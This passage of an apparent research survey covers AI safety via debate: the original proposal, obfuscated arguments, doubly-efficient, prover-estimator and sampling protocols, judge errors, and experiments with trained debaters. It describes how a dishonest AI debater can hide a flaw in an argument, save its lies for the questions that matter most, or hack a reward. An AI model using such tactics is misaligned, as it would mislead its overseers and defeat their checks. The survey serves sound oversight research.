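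Anthropic's lattice results, also from November, are more important in theory. Efficient lattice schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure and, for a fixed number of structured components, runs in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, where n is the size of each component. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding components, so the speed-up for large n matters less. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and none for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers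 in slightly less than exponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The most serious findings may be unpublished. On 2 December, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which they said don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected schemes in these statements. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the speculation, much of which concerns the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect a large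 part of the internet.

If the speculation is right, an overseer that signs its approvals with those curves may need to replace them soon. It can switch to signatures built from hash functions alone, as in one of NIST's post-quantum standards, without changing the rest of its procedure. CIRG recommends designing systems so that a broken scheme is quick to replace, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also asks AI companies to publish which schemes their models failed to break and how hard they tried. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether a scheme has withstood the strongest available attackers or only human ones.

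## Can oversight work without assuming that the attacker is weak?

Most of the defences so far depend on some task being too hard for the attacker, so a better heuristic can defeat them. Debate is meant to work without that assumption. The overseer sets a second AI system against the first and rewards the second for exposing the first's false answers. If the same training produces both systems, an improvement in the attacker also improves its opponent.

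### Two debaters and a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, not a full comparison of the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

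Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They proved that this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The same judge can decide only problems in P without help, and problems in NP with one helper who supplies solutions to check.

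For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. She must also state how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. If the two counts add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half the same way, and after 20 rounds she and Bob disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge has done 20 additions and one primality test instead of a million tests.

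But Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the true counts. For 200-bit numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{100}$ steps, which is too many for a real debater, though not for one with unlimited computing power. They call their complexity results only analogies, and treat the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as something to test by experiment.

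### Arguments with a hidden flaw

The first serious tests used people in place of powerful AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019 on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Two people who understood the problem argued before a judge who knew little physics, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

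Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the judge away from weak points. The team therefore made the debaters narrow each round to one claim. They also let a debater cross-examine an earlier "copy" of the opponent that couldn't see how the argument had developed since. This was meant to keep debaters from changing the meaning of a statement later.

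These rules helped, but in *Debate update* (2020) Barnes and Christiano report a problem they could not fix. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

Their recipe is easiest to see in logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

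1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these statements is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each of the two statements in the same way, and after ten rounds it has 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false. An opponent who knows for some other reason that F is false still doesn't know which statement to attack, and a random choice has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

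The judge can't distrust all arguments of this kind, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then insist that some step must be wrong without saying which one. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks is correct. This evidence comes from a small group of people, and Barnes had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors. But the debaters didn't need unusual skill to hide the errors, which suggests that training could easily lead AI systems to do the same.

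Hard problems make matters worse for the honest debater, who may know that a claim is false without being able to find the error. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is composite without revealing its factors. To argue that the number is prime, a dishonest debater can split the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges and assert that neither contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false. If the honest debater could always tell which, it could find the smaller factor in about a thousand such choices and so break the kind of key that protects much of the internet.

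Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a number's factors is much harder than testing whether it is prime. The physics arguments worried them more because the judge had no such reason to be suspicious.

In theory, limiting the debaters to polynomial time greatly reduces what the judge can verify. The judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, instead of everything in PSPACE. Roughly, MA contains conclusions whose supporting argument is short enough to write out in full and check, possibly using randomness. Conclusions reached by a learned heuristic often have no such argument. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be rightly confident in an approach but unable to justify it to a layperson step by step.

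### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, get rid of obfuscation by accepting this limit. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A liar can't hide an error, because the honest opponent can predict how a person would judge every step. For an argument with T steps, the honest side needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of questions a person has to answer stays constant, however long the argument is.

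An argument that a person can follow may be too long to be useful. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned efficient heuristics whose steps no person can judge. If such a heuristic takes 10,000 steps and the version that a person could follow takes the cube of that, the model would have to write out a trillion steps.

The same article explores a way to keep splitting arguments into parts without writing them out. If the first debater claims to know that a range contains no factor of a number, the second can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the first debater a similar question about the product. The second debater already knows the answer, so it can expose a false claim to this kind of knowledge. This works when debaters can make hard questions together with their answers. It fails for proof-of-work puzzles, such as Bitcoin's, because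 producing even one puzzle with its solution is hard.

### Betting on probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the second debater only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, then has to show that these probabilities are wrong. The debate has d levels and works as follows.

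1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability p that the right answer is "yes". The prover earns a small initial reward if a random draw with probability p matches its answer.
2. The prover bets that p is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the question into q subclaims, from which the answer follows by an agreed rule.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
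4. A trusted random draw picks one combination, and the rule turns it into an answer, 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". If the prover bet that p was too low, it receives this number minus p. If it bet that p was too high, it receives p minus this number. A negative result is a loss.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim to continue with. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
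6. At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims that must all be true for the main claim to hold. One is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator assigns the main claim a probability of 0 and treats exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, because the main claim fails whichever subclaim is false, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check in step 4. The prover must then pick a subclaim, each of which has an estimated probability of 0.9. If a person judges that subclaim next and the prover bets that 0.9 is too low, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Its average gain is exactly zero, even though the estimator has not found the false subclaim.

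The same strategy can defeat honest arguments, though. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true, and that each rests on ten more, down through ten levels. A dishonest estimator can put the main claim at 0, its subclaims at 0.9, the next level at 0.99 and so on. Its numbers are consistent at every step, and by the bottom level they differ from the truth by only one part in 10 billion. The honest prover's reward is about $10^{-10}$, when the last round's reward can be as high as 1. A liar with one well-hidden flaw gets 0, and the difference between the two rewards is too small for any realistic training process to detect.

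Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. Let $z_1,\dots,z_q$ be the true answers to the subclaims, and let $z'_1,\dots,z'_q$ be random answers. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i]\le \varepsilon \ \text{ for each } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the rule gives a wrong conclusion from } z']\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

This definition is from the July 2026 version. An earlier definition used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors.

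An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a stability (ρ) of 10, the worst possible value, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Suppose instead that we conclude a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that conclusion means discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is about 4, however many studies there are.

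### The two halves of the guarantee

The main theorem covers questions of length n drawn from a fixed distribution. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so the rounds closest to the human judge count most.

- **Completeness:** suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly on all but a share γ of questions, and its arguments are ρ-stable on all but a share γ. Then an honest prover can secure an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on a share of at least 1 − 2γ of questions, no matter how powerful the estimator is.
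- **Soundness:** for every prover strategy A and every precision η, there is an estimator against which A's average payoff is at most

$$\frac{\Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta .$$

The size of this estimator is at most proportional to $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, if each call to A counts as one operation.

A prover that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly can earn at most 60 per cent of the honest reward, plus η. Soundness doesn't require stable arguments, so instability doesn't help a liar. But if the prover can find only an unstable argument for a true answer, the debate wrongly rejects that answer. This problem is serious for long chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs, where every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer to check the mathematical parts in the proof language Lean and debating only the rest.

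### An estimator built from the attacker

Soundness doesn't depend on any problem being hard, because the estimator can call the prover's own strategy. The proof constructs it in steps.

1. Start with an estimator that considers every combination of subclaims equally likely.
2. Look for a test, built from a few calls to the prover, that on average can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth.
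3. If there is one, add it to the estimator as a correction that moves its probabilities towards the truth.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to about $2^q/\delta^2$, where δ is the smallest advantage that counts as telling the two apart. Once the corrections end, the prover can't gain by picking out a bad probability, because any reliable way of doing so would itself be a test that tells the two apart.

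This is why learned heuristics don't undermine the theorem. Suppose the prover has learned to factor large numbers, or has noticed how often each variable appears in formulas from a poorly designed 3-SAT generator. An overseer that relied on the difficulty of either problem would have no protection. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can use the same skill by calling the prover.

The overseer needs a copy of the attacker to do this. A developer who trains both debaters has one, but leaderboard organisers usually can't run a private copy of whatever a company uses to choose its training datasets. The theorem's protection also holds only on average over a fixed distribution of questions. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system's advantage is likely to come from what it learns about such a distribution. They think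 it unlikely that any AI system will solve the worst instances of NP-hard problems. If one seems to solve such a problem, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they say it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. An estimator can learn the same things about the questions it trained on, but its probabilities may be poor on unfamiliar questions, just as trained routing networks did badly on unfamiliar maps.

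Even on familiar questions, a guarantee of high average accuracy allows rare lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the debaters reach the right equilibrium and the estimator's precision is $\eta=\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, the prover is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions. With ε = 0.01, the prover could still be wrong on just under 5 per cent of questions, and a prover with bad intentions might save its lies for the questions that matter most.

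### What it costs

The estimator's size grows quickly with the number of subclaims, because it has to handle all $2^q$ combinations. The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. The size also grows with depth. With a stability of 4 and ten levels, the honest reward is $1/4^{11}$, or about 1 in 4 million. The precision η has to be finer than that, and the size depends on η².

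The next table shows the results for ten subclaims per step, a stability of 4, questions of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.01, leaving out the unknown constant in the bound. The last row is for a newer protocol, which the next part explains.

| | 3 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claims at the bottom of the full argument | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| Guaranteed honest reward | 1 in 256 | 1 in 4.2 million |
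| Bound on the estimator's size | $6\times10^{22}$ | $2\times10^{32}$ |
| Debates needed to catch a lie with 99% probability, newer protocol | 293 | 4.8 million |

In both columns, the bound on the estimator is far larger than the number of claims in the full argument, so checking every claim would take less work. The bound grows with depth like $\rho^{2d}$ and the full argument like $q^d$. The theorem therefore guarantees less work only when $q$ is larger than $\rho^2$ and the argument is extremely deep. A trained estimator may need far less than the bound allows, since the proof has to cover every possible prover, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

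Nobody can build the estimator by following the proof either, because each correction in step 3 requires the true answers, which the overseer lacks. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and the overseer has to find it through training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an estimator that has adapted to it.

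### Sampling instead of estimating

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that removes several of these weaknesses. It covers the same stable arguments but uses no probabilities for subclaims and no copy of the attacker. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob checks whether her argument is stable enough, given those answers. If it isn't, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and Alice has to defend it in the same way. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

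Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 published papers support her claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so checking one of the 66 at random finds such a paper about 26 per cent of the time. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single bad one would change the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

For other rules, Bob calculates the right odds by linear programming. He gives the subclaims weights with the smallest possible sum, while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Li and colleagues show that this sum equals the stability ρ. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he hits a false one with probability at least 1/ρ at each level. He then catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ in each debate, and repeating the debate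 makes detection almost certain.

Bob only needs to know how the argument is structured, not where the flaw is, so the guarantee holds for each individual question and every possible Alice, even one with unlimited computing power. This is the clearest example so far of oversight that doesn't depend on the attacker being weak. Each side's best strategy also doesn't depend on what the other does, which should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover.

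The drawback is that this method can take many debates. A lie in a ten-level argument with a stability of 4 may come to light in only about one debate in a million. For wide arguments, a million debates is still far less work than checking every claim, since a ten-level argument with 99 subclaims per step would have about $10^{20}$ claims at the bottom. A person also needn't judge the end of every debate, because an AI system that predicts human verdicts well could run the debates first and show a person only a claim that seems to fail.

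Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. If each step has a stability of at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different, a checker that is right 99 per cent of the time on such an argument needs at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ judgements, or about a million in the example. This total includes Bob's predictions of human judgement as well as the judge's verdicts. The proof assumes that the checker can only ask for judgements and can't examine how people arrive at them. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like computer code, but they hope that a weaker assumption about it might allow better protocols.

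Some tasks may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols with a single prover. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result would not change if a small share of the human judgements were wrong, or if the judgements follow a suitable algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of stability, and the second seems unlikely to hold for human opinions.

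### When the judge makes mistakes

These guarantees treat the judge's verdict as the truth. Stability limits how fast errors grow, but at ρ = 4 an error can still become four times as likely at each level. Over three levels it can become 64 times as likely, so a judge who misjudges 0.1 per cent of the claims at the bottom could cause a wrong conclusion up to 6.4 per cent of the time. Over ten levels the factor is about a million.

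A fallible judge also makes honest provers look guilty. In a three-level debate, a liar may lose as rarely as once in 64 debates, or 1.6 per cent of the time. If the judge errs at random 1 per cent of the time, an honest prover loses at a similar rate, in 1 per cent of its debates. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final claim for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. Asking several people reduces random errors but not the errors they share, and an attacker that has learned what misleads people will look for those shared errors.

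Lechner and colleagues show that judging errors can also multiply during training. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts on a series of questions, without ever seeing the true answers. Let D be the number of wrong answers that the best learner may give before it has learned the task from a perfect judge. If the judge gets k rounds wrong, there are tasks on which every learner gives a number of wrong answers at least proportional to k × D. Ignoring constants, that is on the order of 2,000 wrong answers when D = 20 and k = 100, compared with roughly 165 on a task of similar difficulty for a learner that sees true answers apart from 100 false ones. A debater's share of wrong answers may therefore never fall to the judge's own error rate.

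This result concerns specially built tasks and debaters that cooperate to learn as fast as they can. Opposing debaters can do worse even if the judge is perfect. In one example, the debate is about a single yes-or-no question, and the first debater can use one of two arguments. If it uses the strong argument, the judge returns the right answer whatever the second debater replies. If it uses the weak one, the judge accepts the second debater's reply. A second debater that aims only to limit its worst-case losses has no reason to reply well, since an opponent with the right answer and the strong argument would beat it in every round anyway. It may then agree with whatever the first debater says. One time in four, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, never loses, and so keeps giving the wrong answer.

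Counting only the losses that the second debater could have avoided fixes the problem in this example. The second debater then always contradicts the first, who gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before settling on the right one. But Lechner and colleagues also construct a task on which opposing debaters with this incentive can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. An overseer can't simply tell an untrustworthy system to cooperate, so the comparison is more useful for designing rewards than for replacing debate.

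### Experiments with trained debaters

Experiments with language models give some support to debate, though none comes close to testing the theorems' guarantees. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes training on mathematics tasks with known answers, with another language model as the judge. When the researchers trained a single model to score well with the judge, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate could reduce this problem. However, these tasks are easy to score, and overseers need debate most on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

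*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only one AI system. Debate helped on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of ability, so stronger debaters can't fully make up for a poor judge.

The most direct test of prover-estimator debate is less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to play the game on long reasoning tasks whose answers a program could check. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory. The theorem describes what happens at equilibrium, so one failed attempt doesn't refute it, but an overseer gets the guarantee only if training reaches that equilibrium.
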